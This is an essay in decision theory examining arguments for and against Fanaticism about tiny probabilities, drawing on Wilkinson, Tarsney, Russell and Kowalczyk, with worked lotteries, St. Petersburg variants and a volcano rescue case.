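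The inconsistency could also affect what people do. Someone who uses tail discounting with a 2% cutoff will choose the safe lottery once they know b, but before the research they regard the safe lottery plus B as clearly worse than the risky lottery plus B. In the worked example, they would give up 0.2 units of value to prevent the archaeologists from telling them the answer before they choose, because the risky lottery plus B still dominates after that deduction. It is usually a bad sign when a decision theory recommends giving up value to avoid relevant information, and here the information is about something the choice doesn't affect.

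The objection relies on the idea that if an option would be no better than another whatever we learned, then it is no better now. That seems obvious in most cases, but Russell (2021) points out in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind it is inconsistent with Fanaticism too.

### How much background uncertainty do people have?

The mathematics behind these objections comes from Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), where he uses it to defend a different view. In the August 2020 version, he proves that an option with a higher expected value than another will stochastically dominate it given enough background uncertainty. He also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value comes from a tiny probability of an extreme payoff.

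Tarsney wants a theory of risk that is firm about ordinary cases and permissive about long shots. Standard expected utility theory isn't firm enough for him. Under it, people should maximise the expectation of some increasing function of lives saved, but they can choose the function. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 0.51 chance of saving 10. Stochastic Dominance alone doesn't imply this either, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least one life. But the first option can easily become dominant once we include uncertainty about the rest of the world. A Cauchy distribution with a scale of one life is wide enough.

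He therefore proposes that Stochastic Dominance may be the only requirement we need. On this view, an option is rationally permissible unless some alternative dominates it once we account for all background uncertainty. Expected value is still a good guide in most everyday decisions, but it is not itself a principle of rationality.

The proposal depends on how uncertain people are, and Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value of the world can't avoid the right kind of uncertainty. As Wilkinson describes the reasoning, the value of distant events should roughly follow the number of inhabited planets, and estimates of that number multiply together several very uncertain factors, such as how often life begins. The resulting distribution is wide enough for the proposal to cover many choices like the one between the safe and risky lotteries when the probability of success is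 at least about 1 in a billion, and probably when it is much smaller.

There has to be some limit because the left side of the inequality for dominance can never be greater than ε, so no interval of length v may contain more than ε of B's probability. If one life is at stake and ε is 1 in a billion, uncertainty about the background must extend over at least a billion lives. A totalist who thinks about other galaxies will easily be that uncertain. If ε is 1 in 10^100, as in Dyson's Wager, the uncertainty would have to extend over at least 10^100 lives.

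Wilkinson takes these results as further evidence that people gain little by rejecting Fanaticism, since Stochastic Dominance will commit them to many long shots anyway. He even suggests that some nonzero credence in a suitable distribution for B is enough. That seems insufficient, because the uncertainty must be wide in the middle as well as in the tails. A small credence in very wide distributions gives B long tails, but if most of the remaining probability sits in a narrow range, the sure good will still be more likely to make the difference in reaching targets in that range.

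Wilkinson and Tarsney disagree most about whether background uncertainty should matter at all. Wilkinson treats its influence as a reason to reject any theory that allows it, while Tarsney admits that this influence seems implausible at first but defends it as a consequence of caring about the total. Tarsney's theory also gives a milder result in the Indus Valley case than tail discounting does. It requires the risky option before the research and permits either option afterwards, so he doesn't have to say that the safe option has become better. His theory also permits the donor to buy the bednets, unless their background uncertainty is wide enough to require the risky option even at a probability of 1 in 10^100.

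## Do Wilkinson's premises also count against fanaticism?

The Indology objection rests on a principle about learning, which Russell calls Negative Reflection:

- **Negative Reflection:** if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better now.

He then proves that Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that Fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's objection depends on both principles to reach the opposite conclusion, so its premises can't all be true.

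### A lottery better than anything it can pay

The proof uses a relative of the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 units if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible payment adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every possible payment is finite. Expected value theory therefore ranks the game above every amount it could pay.

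All fanatics must accept some lottery like this, whether or not they maximise expected value. Take a series of prizes that starts at 0, where each later prize is so large that a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is better than the previous prize for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist. Let X pay the nth prize if the coin first lands heads on the nth flip. By Stochastic Dominance, X is better than a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize and nothing otherwise, so by transitivity X is better than the previous prize for certain. This holds for every n, so X is better than any prize it can pay.

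Now let Y use a separate coin and pay one prize further along the series. For someone who ranks lotteries by expected value, the prizes could begin like this:

| First heads | Probability | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 10 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 10 | 200 |
| Flip 4 | 1/16 | 200 | 10,000 |

Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better. But suppose we are about to learn what Y yields. If it yields 200, the choice is between a certain 200 and X, whose coin nobody has flipped yet, and X is better than 200. The same is true if Y yields 1, 10 or 10,000. So Y would be no better than X whatever we learned, but it is better now, which contradicts Negative Reflection.

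This puts fanatics in much the same position as the anti-fanatic who would rather not hear from the archaeologists. If they hold Y and can swap it for X after seeing Y's outcome, they will always swap, and so end up with the lottery they ranked lower at the start. They would give up half a unit to keep the outcome hidden until they could no longer swap, because Y minus half a unit still dominates X.

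### The hike, the show and the sticker

Russell has a smaller complaint about Negative Reflection, and this one involves no infinite lotteries. Many people think that some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. His example is a three-day wilderness hike and a moving one-person show. Adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. Now let a coin decide:

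| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Swapped | Show | Hike |

Sweetened is better than Plain, since it is never worse and may include a sticker. Plain and Swapped give the same probabilities of the same outcomes, so they are equally good. Sweetened must therefore be better than Swapped too. But given heads, the hike with a sticker is not better than the show, and given tails, the show is not better than the hike. By Negative Reflection, Sweetened is not better than Swapped.

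So anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection has to hold that any two outcomes are comparable. Russell is inclined to think they are, but he doesn't want to assume something so controversial.

Fanatics can't escape Russell's main result by appealing to incomparability, however. A related principle, Positive Reflection, holds that if one option would be at least as good as another whatever the answer to a question, it is at least as good before you learn the answer. This principle is compatible with incomparable outcomes, and it still rules out Fanaticism, by almost the same proof. Russell supports it with an argument about the value of information. Suppose you can take an offer, leave it, or commit to taking it only if you learn that taking it is at least as good as leaving it. The conditional plan should be at least as good as leaving the offer, because it lets you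 act on better information. But if Positive Reflection fails, taking the offer can be at least as good as leaving it on every possible answer, yet not at least as good before you learn the answer. The conditional plan then amounts to taking the offer, so it is not at least as good as leaving it, even though it lets you act on better information.

### The argument from distant galaxies

Russell finds a similar problem in an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters, and that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 of them in one state of the world and none in the other:

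| | Probability 0.99 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Project P | 1,000 | 0 |
| Project Q | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| P plus galaxy | 2,000 | 0 |
| Q plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

P is clearly better than Q, since it is much more likely to produce the 1,000 lives. Neither project affects the galaxy, so P should still be better once we count the lives there. It follows that a 0.99 chance of 2,000 lives is better than 1,000 lives for certain. By the same reasoning, a 1% cut in any starting probability is worth accepting if the number of lives doubles. This is a version of Minimal Trade-Offs, and the continuum argument leads from there to Fanaticism.

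The step from the projects alone to the totals relies on a general principle:

- **Separability:** one lottery is better than another exactly when it remains better after we add the same lottery about unaffected events to both.

Background Independence covers only additions of a known amount. Separability also covers uncertain additions, including ones correlated with the choice, as the galaxy is here.

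Russell shows that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance, adapting a result that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published in 2009 and Goodsell later applied to population ethics. Suppose W is the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes, and we also flip a "bonus" coin, which doesn't affect W. J yields 1 life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one life fewer than twice what W yields if it lands tails. K is the same as J, but with heads and tails swapped. Each column of the table gives the result of the bonus coin and the flip on which the main coin first lands heads.

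| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| J | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| K | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J plus K | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W plus W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Taken alone, J gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, while W gives the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. So W is better than J by Stochastic Dominance, and better than K for the same reason. Two applications of Separability then imply that W here and another W in a distant galaxy are together better than J here and K there. But the two combinations produce the same number of lives in every state.

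Wilkinson accepts this in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, where he illustrates the contradiction with a simpler case adapted from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. In gamble H, you play the St. Petersburg game if a coin lands heads, and in gamble T, you play it if the coin lands tails. If we add a copy of H to each, H plus H pays nothing half the time and otherwise pays double, while T plus H always pays the winnings from exactly one game. Both totals have a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. In the remaining half of cases, H plus H pays 0 and T plus H pays 2. T plus H is therefore better than H plus H, even though H and T are equally good.

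Wilkinson concludes that the argument from full Separability is unsound, but he still thinks arguments of this kind, constructed "with some care", make a compelling case for Fanaticism.

### Repairs and what they cost

An obvious repair is to restrict Separability to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell calls this Simple Separability and notes that it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. It also leads to Fanaticism without a long chain of trades. Suppose the choice is between 1 life for certain and a 0.2 chance of 6. Let the distant galaxy contain no lives if the gamble pays off, and otherwise 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 lives with equal probability. The chances of reaching each total are then:

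| Total of at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain plus galaxy | 100% | 80% | 64% | 48% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.2 chance of 6 plus galaxy | 100% | 84% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 20% |

The gamble dominates once we include the galaxy, so by Simple Separability it is also better without the galaxy. For a one-in-a-million chance, a galaxy with up to a million lives and a prize of 1,000,001 would be enough.

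Russell's worry is about the motivation for Separability. If what happens elsewhere is irrelevant because it is the same whichever option we choose, that is a reason to accept Separability for all lotteries, but we know it fails for some. He leaves open whether finite lotteries are special. I think this weakens the case for Simple Separability without removing it, because the judgement about the two projects is compelling on its own and doesn't seem to come from any view about infinite lotteries.

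Another option is to keep full Separability and deny what Russell calls Compensation, the assumption that a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. One such theory scores what happens nearby and far away with separate bounded functions and adds the two scores. It satisfies Separability, Stochastic Dominance and both Reflection principles, and violates Fanaticism. But once the score for a distant galaxy is close enough to its upper bound, no number of extra happy lives there could make up for a serious loss here, which a totalist can't accept.

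To repair the Indology objection, Russell replaces Negative Reflection with a weaker principle:

- **The Sure Thing Principle:** if two lotteries are equally good given that some event does not happen, then one is at least as good as the other overall exactly when it is at least as good given that the event does happen.

Repeated use of this principle covers only questions with finitely many possible answers. The value of the ancient Indus Valley has infinitely many, so the original objection can't use this principle instead. Russell proves a different result by adding Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence, Compensation in both directions, and the assumption that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome is itself good, bad or neutral. Together these imply Fanaticism or its mirror image, Negative Fanaticism, on which any sure loss is better than a tiny risk of a large enough one.

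For example, suppose someone scores a total of n lives as −1/2^n. They are so cautious about gains that they prefer 1 life for certain to an even chance of any number of lives. Adding a known number of lives to every outcome shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and Background Independence holds. But if the formula also applies below zero, the scores fall without limit as the total falls. A total of −10 scores −1,024, and a total of −30 scores about −1.07 billion. This person would therefore accept a certain loss of 10 units to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of losing 30.

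The repaired argument therefore doesn't establish Wilkinson's thesis, since this person satisfies all its premises but rejects Fanaticism. However, tiny risks now dominate this person's decisions, so their position is of little use to anyone who wants tiny probabilities to stop mattering.

Holding Stochastic Dominance and transitivity fixed, Russell sees four positions:

| Position | Fanaticism | Main cost |
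|---|---|---|
| Accept Positive or Negative Reflection | False | Background Independence or Compensation fails |
| Reject both, keep the Sure Thing Principle | Positive or negative form true, unless Background Independence or Compensation fails | Similar arguments support the principles kept and rejected |
| Reject the Sure Thing Principle too | Open | Learning more can be harmful even in simple cases |
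| Allow an even chance of good or bad to be unrankable | Can be avoided in both forms | Many lotteries can't be compared |

He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them, but he also thinks Fanaticism has lost an advantage. Fanaticism used to seem necessary for a simple and systematic theory, but now the fanatic has to restrict Separability and Reflection, while some anti-fanatics can keep both.

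Tarsney's view that Stochastic Dominance may be the only requirement on risky choice belongs in the last row. In his short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. He thinks that in practice any reasonable view must very often rank options by expected value, with some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases.

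### Do infinite lotteries trouble everyone?

Fanatics can reply that infinity causes paradoxes for everybody. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the strange results come from the mathematics of infinite values and divergent series, and that they affect many views equally. Barrett uses a similar argument against fanatics: some of the difficulties they raise for moderate views are general ones that fanatics face too, so these give us little reason to abandon moderation.

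The reply is weak against Russell's proof about Reflection, because Fanaticism is what makes some lotteries better than all their outcomes. Expected utility theory with a bounded utility function satisfies Stochastic Dominance and both Reflection principles even for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. This theory has serious problems, but they already appear in finite cases, such as the choice between 10 units for certain and an even chance of 30.

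Fanatics also can't set infinite lotteries aside and keep the Indology objection, because that objection needs a background B with no worst possible value, and so infinitely many possible values. Russell also thinks we should take such cases seriously because our real uncertainty about the universe covers infinitely many possibilities.

A fanatic could try a narrower exemption from Negative Reflection, covering only lotteries that are better than every one of their possible outcomes. Under expected value theory, this exempts X and Y. The principle still applies to the Indus Valley case if B has a Laplace distribution, since both totals then have finite expected values. The exemption isn't arbitrary, because any outcome of a lottery like Y is bound to disappoint. But anti-fanatics don't need it, and they can fairly object that it protects Fanaticism from one of its own consequences.

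The argument from Simple Separability is safer here because all its lotteries are finite. The debate has continued in *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's paper and later, in its January 2025 issue, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

### Fanaticism about rescues

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, a paper for the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, defends the more limited thesis that, for any number of people we could save for certain and any positive probability, it is better to save some larger number with that probability. A volcano threatens two islands, and a captain has time to sail to only one. The small island has one inhabitant, whom the captain can certainly save. The large island has four, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea is calm enough to reach it.

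Suppose first that the captain has a list of the five people but doesn't know who is where, and each is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Sailing there gives everyone a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Sailing to the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. The large island is better for each of them, so it seems better overall. Now suppose that the captain knows who is where. The numbers saved in calm and stormy weather are the same as before, and it shouldn't matter who the survivors are, so the large island is still better.

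The argument has four premises:

- **The Greater-Chance Principle:** in rescue cases, an option is better if it gives every affected person a greater chance of survival.
- **Impartiality:** saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of others.
- **Statewise Indifference:** two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state.
- **Transitivity.**

With n people on the small island and m on the large one, the large island is better whenever its probability times m is greater than n. Yet Kowalczyk doesn't assume expected value theory. His premises are compatible with some forms of risk aversion, and even with individuals discounting small probabilities, since each person is comparing two chances of the same benefit. But the premises do rule out ignoring small probabilities when we judge what is best overall.

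His premises also conflict in infinite cases, as he admits. In one such case, an endless row of people is in danger. One plan saves the first person, the first two, the first four and so on, with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. Another plan leaves out the first person and saves the same numbers, with the same probabilities, from further along the row. Everyone has a better chance under the first plan. The second person, for example, has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3. But because the numbers and probabilities match, the other premises imply that the plans are equally good.

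Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single correct meaning in infinite cases. He compares the word to "fewer" in Galileo's puzzle about square numbers. There seem to be fewer squares than whole numbers, since some whole numbers aren't squares, yet we can pair each whole number with its own square. Mathematicians can extend the idea of "fewer" to infinite collections in more than one way, all of which agree about finite collections. If "better" works like this, we needn't decide which premise to restrict, because the finite argument succeeds either way.

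That would answer the charge that the restriction is arbitrary, but it gives an anti-fanatic no new reason to accept the Greater-Chance Principle in finite cases. Suppose there are 1,000 people on the small island and two billion on the large one, and the captain has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the large one. If nobody knows who is where, sailing for the large island roughly doubles everyone's chance of survival, from about one in two million to one in a million. But it also means that almost certainly nobody survives, when the captain could have saved 1,000 people. An anti-fanatic can say that this matters in its own right, but they must then defend a choice that halves everyone's chance of living, which I find harder to accept than violating Separability.

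Kowalczyk suggests that our reluctance in such cases reflects how badly we estimate tiny probabilities. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If that estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved could be between 0.25 and 2.25, so we couldn't be sure that the donation was better than saving one life. This is a good reason to hesitate over real offers, but it doesn't explain why people still hesitate when the example stipulates the probability.
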